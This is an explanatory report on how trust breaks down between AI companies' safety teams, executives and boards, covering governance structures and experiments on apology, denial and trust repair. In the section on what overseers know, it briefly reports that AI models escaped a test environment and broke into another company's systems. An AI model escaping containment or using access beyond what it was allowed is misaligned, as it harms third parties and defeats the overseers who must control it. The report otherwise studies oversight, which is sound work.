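# Trust breakdown between safety oversight and leadership inside AI companies

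## Who oversees whom in an AI company, and what it means for trust to break

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build the most capable AI models, and their own safety policies treat some of those models as possible causes of catastrophe. Most of the checking happens inside the company. A safety team, whose job is to find, measure or reduce the models' risks, runs tests and reports to executives, who decide what to build and when to release it. A board of directors supervises the executives, sometimes through a safety committee. Companies also occasionally give an outside evaluator, an independent organisation, access to their models or records. This system depends on executives telling directors the truth and on employees being able to report bad news without being punished. Since 2020, people inside Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have said publicly that one of these conditions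 no longer held.

### Who can remove whom

In an ordinary company, stockholders elect the directors and can remove them, the directors choose and oversee the chief executive, and the chief executive's management hires and fires everyone else, including the safety team. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's account of its own governance, describes this chain and concludes that all the key mechanisms of corporate law push directors towards the stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic and OpenAI have both restructured the top of the chain to weaken that push, but their safety researchers still work for people whom the research may embarrass.

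Anthropic created a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. The trust elects and removes a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the share offering that was completed in November (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). The seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything else, including the remaining board seats.

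The trust has less control over Anthropic's board than it appears to. Its appointees became a majority when the pharmaceutical executive Vas Narasimhan joined, as Anthropic announced. By October 2026 one of the trust's four seats was empty, leaving three directors on each side, and the chief executive could break a tie under the rules then in force, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) by the pseudonymous loops, who also points out that the agreement governing the trust is not public. The trust's power over one designated seat is limited further, according to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), in which the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 relays a TechCrunch report. If the trust chooses a director for that seat, or removes one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board and is the company's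 president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story.

A nonprofit oversees OpenAI. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments that the state's attorney general obtained before letting the company restructure. Under these commitments, the nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to halting a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The listed commitments don't give the committee any power over the people who build the models.

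OpenAI's safety committee has become more independent. When OpenAI (2024) announced the first version, the chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member. The present chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has no seat on the company's board. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, he was the only nonprofit director without one in September 2026. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has since added Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The nonprofit's directors can remove the company's directors, but most of them sit on both boards.

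Google's arrangements are harder to describe, because Google DeepMind's published safety framework mentions only "appropriate corporate governance bodies". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written safety policies of twelve companies and found board-level risk committee oversight only at OpenAI, the Korean company Naver and, with partial credit, Anthropic. Anthropic has since given its board a safety and risk committee of two directors. The scores cover only written policies, and practice may be better or worse.

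### What each of them knows

Directors' power to dismiss someone is little use if they don't know there is a reason to. The safety team knows which tests it ran, how hard it pushed the model, and which odd result the summary left out. Executives know things the safety team usually does not, such as the launch date promised to a customer or how much cash the company has. Directors privately know what the lawyers advised, what complaints people made in confidence, and whether the board is thinking of replacing the chief executive, which an employee deciding whether to speak up would very much want to know.

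Boards mostly learn about risks through executives. Under the policies that Stelling and colleagues read, test reports at Anthropic went to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who then shared their decisions with the board and the trust. At OpenAI, the reports went to a Safety Advisory Group, which advises the leadership, though the leadership may decide without it. When Kolter became chair of OpenAI's board committee, The Decoder reported that senior management would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major releases.

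Delaware's terms partly address this. Kolter may observe every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he must receive everything the directors regularly receive, plus any other information they get on safety and security. These terms don't help when management withholds information from all the directors.

Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. But he was describing his own committee, and the dates and reasons are not public. Not For Private Gain notes that the members are part-time and that there is no public evidence they have dedicated staff. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Not For Private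 Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier containment failures.

Outside evaluators can compare companies, which nobody inside one can do. They have no power to dismiss anyone, and although a company cannot dismiss them, it can end their access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the terms of such access with unusual openness. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' raw written reasoning. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but they could redact non-public information about themselves, and any of them could have withdrawn partway through without the public finding out. METR adds that its work relies on good relations with companies, so it needed a stronger reason to contest a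 redaction. Access can also take other forms, as when Anthropic separately gave METR (2026) unpublished material for a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report.

### Trust and its three grounds

Oversight requires some trust because no director can check everything. A part-time director cannot rerun the tests or read the internal messages, and even a full-time one with a staff would have to choose what to look at. Directors take the rest on someone's word, but a director who takes the chief executive's word for everything is not doing an overseer's job, which is to check.

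Much of the research on organisations uses a definition of trust that fits this situation well. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". People who trust someone in this sense are willing to depend on that person because they expect them to do something that matters, whether or not they can monitor or control what the person does.

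Mayer and colleagues trace that expectation to three beliefs about the other person, and each can fail while the others hold.

- *Ability* is skill in the matter at hand. It does not carry over: a superb engineer may be hopeless at judging what a board needs to hear.
- *Benevolence* is wanting good for the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it.
- *Integrity* is sticking to principles which that person finds acceptable.

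Under the third definition, integrity depends partly on whether the observer accepts the person's principles, which matters a good deal in AI companies. Someone who openly and consistently puts profit first may be perfectly honest, but has integrity only in the eyes of people who accept that principle. A safety researcher and an executive can therefore fall out over integrity even if neither has lied.

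Employees need trust as much as directors do, because reporting a bad result to a manager is risky. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, people take such a risk when their trust in the other party exceeds the risk they perceive. A manager's predictability is not enough to earn that trust. In their example, nobody brings bad news to a boss who always "shoots the messenger," because everyone knows how that boss will react. A company can therefore get more reports by earning more trust or by making reporting less dangerous, as anonymous channels do. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, promised rules against retaliation, and provided a route to the directors for complaints about that officer. OpenAI's framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not promise non-retaliation.

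An overseer should want warranted trust, meaning trust that matches how trustworthy the other party is. More trust can make oversight worse, as when a charming executive persuades a board to relax.

### One skipped test, three readings

In an invented case, a company's safety policy requires a nine-day test of whether each new model can help a novice break into an electricity supplier's network. The company releases a model without running the test, a week after the directors saw a slide that read "evaluations complete". A month later, a member of the safety team mentions the missing test to a director.

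The director may conclude that the executive in charge made a mistake. An earlier version of the model had passed, the executive wrongly thought that was enough, and nobody kept a list. This is a *competence violation*, a breach blamed on a lack of skill, knowledge or care.

Or the director may learn that the slide was an old template nobody had updated, and that the executive dropped the test to save nine days. The executive gave no thought to the directors who would have to answer for the release, or to the safety team that would be blamed if it went wrong. This is a *benevolence violation*, a breach attributed to not caring about the other side's interests.

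In the worst case, the executive knew the slide was false and let it stand. That would be an *integrity violation*, a breach attributed to dishonesty or to principles the other side rejects. The part about principles also covers an executive who thinks the test is just for show, believes the evaluations that matter are complete, and would readily say so if asked.

The missing test and the slide are the same in every version. Only the director's belief about what the executive was thinking changes, and the director has to infer that from limited evidence, such as who received which message, whether the same test had gone missing before, and how quickly the executive owned up. Mayer and colleagues describe the general problem using a manager whose subordinate botches an important task. The manager may attribute the failure to the subordinate's ability, benevolence or integrity. They add that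 staff who learn that a manager acted on orders from above stop doubting the manager's integrity. Those staff presumably begin to wonder about whoever gave the orders.

The two sides will often disagree about whether a violation of trust was a mistake or a lie. An executive would much rather call it a mistake, which a researcher whose warnings led to no action for a year will find hard to believe. The distinction matters because experiments suggest that a response that helps after one kind of violation can fail after another.

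The executive could also lose trust in the researcher, for example if the researcher took the company's test schedule to a journalist instead of going to a director. The executive would call that an integrity violation because the researcher had promised to keep such information confidential. The researcher would cite a duty to the public, and both positions could be fair.

### Four questions for every case

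The disputes at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic differ in almost everything, including how much of the record is public. Comparing them takes a fixed set of questions:

1. Who lost trust in whom?
2. What kind of violation did they allege?
3. What response followed?
4. What does later conduct show about recovery?

Answers to the first question need names where they are available. Mayer and colleagues built their model for one party's trust in one other party, and warn that it does not cover mutual trust. A board or a safety team is several people who may disagree, so "the staff lost trust in the leadership" is usually an oversimplification. Where both sides claim injury, each claim needs its own answers. The word "allege" is in the second question because outsiders seldom see enough to settle which interpretation was right.

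*Trust repair* is anything said or done to restore trust after a breach, including an apology or a flat denial. A *substantive response* is one that imposes a loss or binds future conduct, such as a penalty, a new control or a dismissal.

For the fourth, statements of renewed confidence are weak evidence, because people make them for many reasons. Mayer and colleagues insist on measuring trusting behaviour by what people do, and they count monitoring as a sign of its absence. Following them, this report counts trust as recovered when the injured party again makes itself dependent on the other and the relationship lasts. Trust has recovered if a researcher takes the next alarming result to the same manager and the two are still working together well afterwards, or if an executive gives a safety team back its access to confidential plans and leaves it in place. It has not recovered if a board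 reinstates a chief executive and then has lawyers check every statement. That board may still be overseeing the company better than it did before the breach, which is a reason to judge the quality of oversight separately from the recovery of trust.

Another reason reinstatement is a poor guide to trust is that people often cooperate without it. Mayer and colleagues name two of the causes: controls that would punish betrayal, and a lack of alternatives. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days. A return made under pressure shows who had more power but is very weak evidence of trust.

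The worst distortion in measuring trust arises because the people who trust leadership least after a breach are the most likely to resign, and some who stay will decide that speaking up is not worth it. A survey of the team a year later would then show more confidence and fewer complaints, even if nobody had changed their mind. Evidence on recovery should therefore include departures and any sign of whether bad news still reaches the top. Outside evaluation has the same problem, since METR's published report could have looked exactly as it does now if a fifth company had joined the exercise and left halfway through.

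## Experiments on apology, denial and silence

If a director asks an executive about an allegedly skipped safety test, the executive can apologise, deny the accusation, blame someone else or decline to discuss it. Psychologists and management researchers have tested how such responses affect trust, usually by showing people an accusation and a reply and then asking how much they trust the accused. In their best-known result, an apology restored more trust than a denial when the accusation was incompetence, but less when it was dishonesty. This is a problem for boards because they depend on executives to admit what they have done.

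### The accountant's tax return

Most of this research builds on two experiments by Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*. Students played a manager who had to decide whether to hire a senior tax accountant. They watched a video of a recruiter interviewing the applicant, Ms Ballou, both played by actors. The recruiter mentions that people at Ballou's old firm accuse her of filing a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. In one version they blame her poor knowledge of the tax code, and in the other they say she did it on purpose. Ballou either admits it, apologises and promises that it won't happen again, or denies it and blames office politics. The recruiter has no proof either way.

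A pilot study first checked that an accusation alone would do damage. In it, 71 other students rated Ballou just before and just after hearing the accusation, without seeing her reply. The accusation of deliberate misfiling, which was only hearsay from former colleagues, cut their rating of her integrity from 5.11 to 2.14 on a seven-point scale, and their willingness to hire her from 4.84 to 2.00. This should worry executives as much as safety researchers, since either can face a false accusation.

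In the main experiment, 200 students each saw one version of the full interview. When Ballou was accused of deliberate misfiling, students who saw her deny it rated her integrity higher than those who saw her apologise (4.39 against 2.73) and were more willing to hire her (4.45 against 3.57). When she was accused of ignorance, students who saw her apologise rated her integrity higher than those who saw her deny it (5.32 against 4.27), but were only slightly more willing to hire her (4.56 against 4.22). No answer brought willingness to hire back to the level that the pilot group had reported before the accusation.

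### Why a confession costs more when honesty is at stake

Kim and colleagues explain the pattern by what people infer from a single act. People assume that an honest person won't cheat even when it is safe, whereas a dishonest person often behaves honestly because cheating wouldn't benefit them or because someone is watching. They therefore treat one dishonest act as strong evidence of dishonesty, but one honest act as only weak evidence of honesty. When judging competence, they give more weight to a success than to a failure, because a skilled person can have a bad day but an unskilled person can rarely do a difficult job by luck.

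The asymmetry can be steep, as some invented numbers show. Suppose honest executives mislead their board in 1% of their reports and dishonest ones in 20%. A director who catches one misleading report should multiply the odds that the executive is dishonest by 20. An accurate report multiplies those odds by 80/99, or about 0.81, so it takes roughly fourteen accurate reports to cancel one misleading one. Now suppose a skilled engineer fixes a very hard fault half the time and an unskilled one 1% of the time. One success multiplies the odds that the engineer is skilled by 50, while one failure only about halves them. A director who reasons this way is being fair if the assumed rates are roughly right.

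A person who apologizes admits guilt and promises to do better. If they acted out of ignorance, the admission does little damage to trust and the promise is believable, because people can learn what they didn't know, such as the tax code. When the charge is dishonesty, the admission nearly settles the matter against them, and the promise is hard to believe because a dishonest person would make it too. Someone who denies the charge makes no promise to improve but leaves room for doubt about their guilt, which helps most when the charge is dishonesty.

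The scores fit the integrity half of this theory better than the competence half. If an apology for ignorance works by persuading people that the person will perform well in future, it should raise ratings of competence, but these were barely higher after an apology (4.56) than after a denial (4.46). The apology did raise Ballou's perceived integrity, which accounted for the effect on hiring in the researchers' statistical analysis. A simpler explanation is that admitting a mistake makes a person look honest.

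### When the truth comes out

In their second experiment, the researchers showed the same interviews to 444 new students, then gave them a memo from the firm's personnel department about the state accountancy board's investigation of Ballou. In one version the board had cleared her, and in the other it had found evidence of "malfeasance", though she kept her licence in both. The table gives the average ratings, out of seven, from both of Kim and colleagues' experiments.

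| Accusation | State of the evidence | Integrity after apology | Integrity after denial | Hiring after apology | Hiring after denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Hearsay only | 5.32 | 4.27 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| Ignorance | Found guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Ignorance | Cleared | 5.34 | 5.07 | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| Deliberate | Hearsay only | 2.73 | 4.39 | 3.57 | 4.45 |
| Deliberate | Found guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.82 |
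| Deliberate | Cleared | 3.39 | 5.30 | 4.38 | 5.67 |

The second row is the most useful for an executive. When Ballou had made a mistake out of ignorance, denied it and then lost the ruling, students rated her integrity at 2.62, about the same as if she had cheated on purpose, so her denial had turned a competence violation into an integrity violation. The word "malfeasance" in the ruling may have made the mistake look worse than it was, but students who read the same ruling after an apology still rated her integrity at 4.60.

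Falsely denying deliberate misfiling damaged reputation much less. Once the board had found Ballou guilty, students thought her about equally dishonest whether she had lied about it (2.72) or confessed (2.63). Kim and colleagues call this an irrational reward for lying, and point out that most of their measures showed almost no penalty. Willingness to hire was an important exception, at 4.07 after a confession and 2.82 after a lie. Of the students' ratings, it is the closest to a decision a board would make.

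An innocent person who apologises to smooth things over is also seen as having less integrity than one who denies the accusation. Students rated Ballou's integrity at 3.39 when they saw her apologise for deliberate misfiling and then learned that she hadn't done it, compared with 5.30 when she had denied it.

### Declining to comment and shifting blame

Executives and researchers often feel unable to apologize or deny an accusation, because a lawyer has told them to keep quiet or because the facts are confidential. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) tested this kind of silence in *Silence Speaks Volumes*. They showed 102 graduate business students the tax-return interview, with an added version in which Ballou won't say whether the accusation is true, explaining that the details should stay between her and her old firm.

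When the job candidate was accused of deliberate misfiling, her refusal to comment received an integrity rating of 3.57, between the denial (4.41) and the apology (2.22). Students were only slightly more willing to hire her after the refusal than after the apology. When she was accused of ignorance, the refusal scored about as low as the denial (4.17 and 4.21), and the apology scored highest (4.98). Only 16 to 18 students saw each version, so the smaller gaps could easily be due to chance.

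Their second experiment is closer to the disputes at AI companies, because the accused is a chief executive. In Singapore, 241 undergraduates watched news reports about a technology company in financial trouble. Its chief executive asks employees to take a pay cut averaging 10% and promises to give up stock worth about 10% of his own pay. The employees agree, partly because of that promise. A month later, a newspaper quotes anonymous insiders who allege that he received the stock anyway, because his contract gave the company no way to take it back. In one version of the article, the insiders say he knew this when he made the promise; in the other, they say he didn't.

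Denial helped the chief executive less than it had helped Ballou. When the insiders said the chief executive knew, students rated his integrity at 2.81 after a denial, 2.49 after a refusal to comment and 2.27 after an apology. The denial scored about half a point higher than the apology, compared with more than two points in the job interview. When the insiders said he didn't know, the apology (4.70) again scored higher than both the denial (3.99) and the refusal (3.60). The two experiments used different students, countries and stories, so they can't show why the advantage of denying dishonesty shrank.

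Ferrin and colleagues think silence fails because people tend to believe a claim as soon as they understand it and reject it only if something prompts them to, which a refusal to comment doesn't do. Many students regarded the chief executive's refusal as legitimate, with a median rating of 4.33 out of 7, but it didn't help him much.

The researchers conclude from this that using silence to dodge blame generally backfires. But in both experiments, silence served people guilty of dishonesty at least as well as an apology, which would have been the honest response. Silence does more harm to people who made an honest mistake, and in the job interview it also did worse than a denial, which is the answer an innocent person would want to give. If executives accuse a safety researcher of leaking and the researcher's lawyer forbids any reply, the researcher could look guilty even if innocent.

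Shifting the blame follows a similar pattern. In *When More Blame is Better than Less* (Kim, Dirks and colleagues, 2006), 189 students judged an accountant who apologised for a misfiled return and either accepted the blame or pointed to outside causes. Accepting the blame repaired trust better when the problem was ignorance, while pointing to outside causes worked better when it was dishonesty. The researchers note that people are least likely to believe an excuse when the accused most needs one, but suggest that even a doubtful excuse may be better than none after an integrity violation. An executive who has misled a board usually has a plausible excuse available, such as legal advice or a competitor's launch date.

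### Judgement by groups

All of these students judged alone, whereas directors talk to each other. Kim, Cooper and colleagues (2012), in *Repairing Trust with Individuals vs. Groups*, used the same job interview with 673 students. Each student rated Ballou twice, once alone and once in a group of three to six after five minutes' discussion. Half did the group rating first. The researchers analysed the 142 groups that correctly identified both the accusation and Ballou's reply.

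On first ratings alone, groups scored Ballou's integrity lower than individuals did (3.87 against 4.42) and were less willing to hire her (4.13 against 4.78). The difference came mostly from cases where she gave the less effective answer, apologising for dishonesty or denying ignorance. When she gave the more effective answer, groups and individuals did not differ significantly.

The harshness also lasted beyond the group discussion. Students who then rated Ballou alone gave her 3.86 for integrity, compared with 4.39 from students who had not yet discussed her. Rating her alone first did not make the later group verdict milder. Kim and colleagues found that the group effect was explained by the arguments people heard and not by pressure to conform, although their measure of pressure was not very reliable. They also concede that the theory may need amending for competence, because competence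 ratings again did not follow the predicted pattern.

If boards work like this, an executive gains little from winning over directors one at a time before a meeting. The researchers suggest that an accused person might do better by limiting the discussion or joining it. A chief executive who sits on the board can do both, which is a good reason for the other directors to meet without management. But the groups' harsher verdicts weren't necessarily better. Nobody in the experiment knew whether Ballou was guilty, so the groups may just have been more unfair. Directors also have alliances and years of shared history, which a five-minute discussion among students can't reproduce.

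### Where the results conflict

Five of the experiments described so far use the same misfiled tax return, and all five come from overlapping teams of four researchers. Tests by other researchers are therefore more informative than another repetition by these teams, and their results are mixed.

The accused is a company in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis, 2017). The researchers gave 282 students in Sweden newspaper articles about Renergi, an invented Swedish energy company whose executives allegedly bribed foreign officials on the company's instructions. Some students read that investigators hadn't finished and that the alleged recipients denied everything. Others read about hidden-camera footage of an Indian official taking a bribe from a Renergi executive. The company then either apologised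 or dismissed the accusation as groundless.

When the evidence was weak, the students gave an integrity rating of 3.59 after the denial and 2.44 after the apology. The researchers expected the footage to reverse this, but the rating was still higher after the denial, at 3.16 compared with 2.43. The footage did remove most of the denial's advantage on the students' willingness to rely on the company. That was 2.61 after the denial and 2.46 after the apology, a difference that could be due to chance.

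This conflicts less with the tax-return experiments than the title suggests. Students rated the strength of the footage at only 4.84 out of seven, so many still saw room for doubt, whereas Ballou's students had an official ruling. Fuoli and colleagues add that Swedes trust their courts and may have assumed that a guilty company wouldn't dare lie. The researchers also explain why earlier research on corporate crises had usually favoured apology. Most of it dealt with accidents such as plane crashes and faulty products, which resemble competence violations, and some of the apologies came with compensation or an explanation.

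In an experiment with 368 participants, published in 2018, researchers compared an apology for an organisation's ethical failure with an excuse and with a refusal to accept blame. Participants found the apology more credible, which raised their trust, but it also made them hold the organisation more responsible, which lowered it. The net effect on trust will depend on the case. If everyone already knows the organisation did it, an apology won't make people hold it much more responsible, so the gain in credibility should matter more.

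In *Denial and Empathy* (2019), denial had no general advantage over apology. In the experiment, 240 American undergraduates imagined that a boss's dishonesty had deprived them of a promotion or their whole department of its bonuses. The boss then apologised or denied responsibility, with or without showing sympathy for their anger. Students were more willing to depend on the boss after a denial than after an apology when the imagined loss was the promotion, but not when everyone had lost a bonus. Sympathy raised ratings of the boss's integrity after a denial but made no difference after an apology. Even with sympathy, the average integrity rating was only 2.30 out of seven.

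A later paper, *Denials and apologies*, tested people with more experience of work. Its first experiment used 251 American adults who had been employed for an average of almost 24 years. They imagined a business partner who withdraws 40% of his staff from a joint project. Willingness to reconcile averaged 4.03 out of seven after his denial and 3.18 after his apology. However, the partner also gave different reasons for the withdrawal. In the denial, he said a former employee had hired away his best people. In the apology, he said he had moved them to a more attractive deal. People would more readily forgive the first reason whether he denied or apologized, so the result is poor evidence about apologies.

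These experiments suggest that when someone faces an unproven accusation of deliberate dishonesty, a flat denial usually protects trust at least as well as a bare apology in the short run. The advantage varies a lot, and solid proof can erase or reverse it. The practical case for apologising after an honest mistake looks stronger, because apology worked better for the accountant and the chief executive, and because a false denial did so much damage once the truth came out.

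### From a job interview to a boardroom

Like the recruiter in the experiments, directors of an AI company often learn of a problem second-hand, from colleagues of the accused. As with the skipped safety test, the listener has to decide whether the accused was careless or deceitful, and Kim and colleagues warn that this judgement may determine whether a manager trusts the person again. An executive therefore has a strong interest in persuading the board that the breach was a mistake before apologising for it.

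Other features of the experiment fit AI companies badly. Ballou was a stranger, so her one answer made up much of what the students knew about her. A board may have watched its chief executive for years, and a tenth small evasion means something different from a first. Researchers also agree little about how a long relationship affects trust repair. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which admitting fault restored cooperation better after short interactions and denial did so after longer ones, but they still expected their own pattern to hold in longer relationships. In the group study, they cite evidence that trust may be easier to repair in long-standing relationships.

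The students also had only one encounter with the accused and filled in their questionnaires soon afterwards. They couldn't ask a second question, request the tax return or telephone the client. A good director will make the equivalent checks, and the test logs may disprove a denial that seemed convincing in a ten-minute video. In a company the two sides also meet again, so a lie can bring later penalties, which these experiments mostly leave out.

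The students weren't really hiring Ballou, so they wouldn't lose money if she cheated and faced no consequences for refusing her. A board that stops trusting its chief executive may face resignations, angry investors and a difficult search for a replacement, and any of these could tempt directors to accept a weak denial. The stakes might equally make directors more suspicious, and the experiments can't show which would happen.

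The accusations were also unusually clear-cut, since each version of the tax-return story presented students with a failure of either knowledge or honesty. In a real dispute, a single release decision can involve carelessness, self-interest and a misleading statement. None of the experiments was designed to test a benevolence violation separately, though a safety team that thinks its leaders don't care may be alleging one. An apology might work better after that kind of violation, since it can show concern as well as guilt, but this is a guess.

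### Raised trust and warranted trust

Most of these experiments count trust as repaired when ratings go up. An overseer, however, needs to trust honest people more than dishonest ones, and raising ratings conflicts with that goal whenever a guilty person can gain trust by lying. If everyone denies wrongdoing, a listener cannot use the denial to tell who is guilty. In the first tax-return experiment, a guilty Ballou who denied deliberate misfiling would have received the same average integrity rating, 4.39, as an innocent one.

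The table allows a rough estimate of when lying helps a guilty person. If guilt stays unproven, denying deliberate misfiling gains 0.88 points on willingness to hire (4.45 against 3.57). If proof emerges, it loses 1.25 (2.82 against 4.07). A guilty person who cares only about that rating would do better to lie as long as the chance of exposure is below about 41%. This figure combines two different groups of students and treats ratings as if they were money, so it shouldn't be taken literally for a company, but it does show how much depends on the chance of discovery. Perceived integrity had no such threshold, because lying raised it a lot when the truth stayed hidden and didn't lower it when the truth came out.

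Fuoli and colleagues have the same worry about whole companies. Companies usually know more than the public about what they did, and a denial works best in the first days of a scandal, when most people are paying attention and there is little evidence. *Denial and Empathy* warns that guilty people could combine denial with sympathy to win "unwarranted trust repair". Executives have a similar advantage over their directors. An executive who tells researchers that he understands their fears, and then denies having misled anyone, may calm the staff without giving the board any new reason to believe him.

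Kim and colleagues suggest giving people a stronger reason to be honest, by trusting them more when they own up or less when they lie. For a board, this would mean treating an executive who confesses early clearly better than one whose similar breach is discovered later, and telling executives so in advance. Directors can only be so lenient, because an executive who confesses to misleading them has still misled them, and they may be right to dismiss that person. But if executives are dismissed whether they confess or are found out, the next one in trouble has a strong reason to deny it and hope that nobody checks.

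## How trust recovers over time after broken promises and organisational scandals

The students who judged Ms Ballou never saw what she did next, but directors can usually watch how an executive behaves in the months after misleading them, because that person often still attends their meetings. Researchers have studied this slower recovery of trust in two settings. In the laboratory, people play a game for money with a partner who cheats them and then behaves well. In the field, researchers reconstruct what a company did after a scandal and who trusted it again.

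Much of this work separates verbal responses, such as apologies, denials and promises, from substantive ones, such as paying compensation or submitting to an outside inspector. A dishonest person can give a verbal response as easily as an honest one, so a promise becomes substantive only if someone can enforce it.

### A partner who cheats twice and then reforms

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, had 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, play seven rounds of a game with the same unseen partner. A player starts each round with $6 and can keep it or pass it to the partner. If the player passes it, the experimenters triple it to $18, and the partner decides how much to give back. Compared with keeping the $6, passing it leaves the player $3 better off if the partner returns half ($9) and $6 worse off if the partner returns nothing. A player who cares only about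 money, and expects to get back either $9 or nothing, should pass only if the chance of getting the $9 is above two thirds.

The partner was fictitious and followed a script, returning nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. After every round the players learned what the partner had decided, even if they had kept their money. At the end, the experimenters drew one round at random and paid each player their earnings from that round.

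Only the partner's handwritten notes differed between players. Before each of the first two rounds, half of the players received a note falsely promising that the partner would return $12. The other half received no note, so their partner had been greedy but hadn't lied. Before the third round, some players in each half received an apology for taking so much, some a promise to return $9 every time, some both, and some nothing.

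Players whose partner had been greedy but had not lied recovered almost all of their trust without receiving any message. Schweitzer and colleagues' long-run earnings projections imply that about 89% of these players would eventually pass their money, compared with about 52% of players whose partner had also lied and who likewise received no later message. The table compares the researchers' fitted curves from the third round on, when the partner began to behave well.

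| Effect on the share of players who passed, in percentage points | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Projected long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies, with no later message | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 | −37 |
| Promise, after no lies | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 | 0 |
| Promise, after lies | +7 | +12 | +11 | +10 | +8 |
| Apology, after no lies | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 | +2 |

The lies made no difference in round 3, because by then most players in both groups were keeping their money. The two groups differed only afterwards, when the same good behaviour won back more of the players who hadn't heard a lie. Measuring trust just after the breach would therefore have missed the damage the lies did.

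When the partner had not lied, a promise sped up recovery a great deal, but by round 6 players who had received no promise had nearly caught up. After lies, the same promise raised the passing rate by only 7 points in round 3. Players did remember a kept promise. In a survey after the game, players whose partner had not lied rated the partner's trustworthiness at 4.77 out of 7 if they had received only a promise and 3.48 if they had received nothing, although by then the two groups were passing about equally often. After lies, the ratings were 2.65 and 2.21.

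The apology on its own had no reliable effect. In the experiments with Ms Ballou, the apology included a promise that it wouldn't happen again. Schweitzer and colleagues point out this difference, and their results suggest that the promise may explain much of that apology's effect. But the apology they tested was minimal, with no explanation, no offer of money back and no mention of the lies.

A real partner would also have earned less overall by lying than by being merely greedy. Averaged over the different round-3 messages, the players' choices would have earned a lying partner $12.10 a round in the first two rounds, compared with $8.53 for a greedy one. Over the next four rounds, the liar would have earned $3.95 a round and the greedy partner $6.48. Relative to the greedy partner, the liar would have gained about $7 and then lost about $10, and would keep losing about $2.50 a round after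 that if the projection is right. These later losses occur only if the game continues, so the calculation is different for an executive who expects to leave after the next product launch.

### How far the seven rounds can be trusted

A 90-minute session is weak evidence for Schweitzer and colleagues' conclusion that trust harmed by deception "never fully recovers". They estimated long-run trust by extending a curve fitted to four rounds of good behaviour, and their estimate of a 37-point gap has a standard error of 17 points. The gap might have closed if the experiment had included twenty honest rounds.

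The lies also raised the share of players who passed in round 2 by 35 percentage points, so more of the deceived players actually lost money, while many of the others only learned that they would have lost it. Some of the lasting damage to trust could therefore come from the loss rather than the lie. Players who passed early, and so lost more, tended to recover their trust faster, which is evidence against this explanation. But those players may have been more trusting to begin with, and the experimenters didn't control who lost money.

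When the experimenters announced the last round, players became much less willing to pass. Some of what looked like restored trust was probably players calculating that their partner wanted the game to continue. Mayer and colleagues would count that as cooperation without trust.

The design also made recovery easier than it usually is, because players saw the partner's good behaviour without risking anything. A safety researcher who stops taking bad results to a manager won't find out whether the manager would now handle them well, so distrust can last even when the manager has changed. A manager who wants to regain trust could let researchers see how the company handled other people's results, so that they have some evidence before they risk reporting their own.

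### Compensation, penalties and controls

*When Talk Is Not Cheap* (Bottom, Gibson and colleagues, 2002) tested whether paying something works better than apologising. In the study, 225 students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does well if both cooperate but can do slightly better by exploiting the other. Each point added one percentage point to a player's chance of winning $10. Players earned 3.6 points each if both cooperated and 0.03 each if neither did. A player who exploited a cooperative partner earned 4 points, and the partner earned none.

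The partner, again a script, cooperated for 5 or 15 rounds, then played several hostile rounds before apologising and suggesting a return to cooperation. Some players received only this message, while the partner also offered others one or two rounds in which they could take the full 4 points and it would take nothing. One such round was worth 40 cents to the player on average.

The researchers then announced that five rounds remained, which left a purely selfish player no reason to cooperate, and counted how often players still did. Players who had received only words cooperated in 2.16 of the five rounds on average, compared with 3.50 after the offer of one round and 3.32 after the offer of two. In those rounds, 40% of players never cooperated after words alone, compared with 11% after the smaller offer. Doubling the payment made no reliable difference, and neither payment covered what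 players had lost. Bottom and colleagues infer that the payment mattered mainly as a sign that the partner was serious.

They also let the injured player choose the compensation, and the wording of the offer mattered a lot. When the partner asked "What will it take for you to cooperate again?", 26 of 43 players asked for nothing and mostly stayed hostile. The researchers suspected that the question put the burden on the victim, so they recruited 40 more students and changed it to "What can I do to get you to cooperate again?" Those players cooperated in an average of 3.85 of the last five rounds, the highest figure in the experiment, and asked for less than they had lost.

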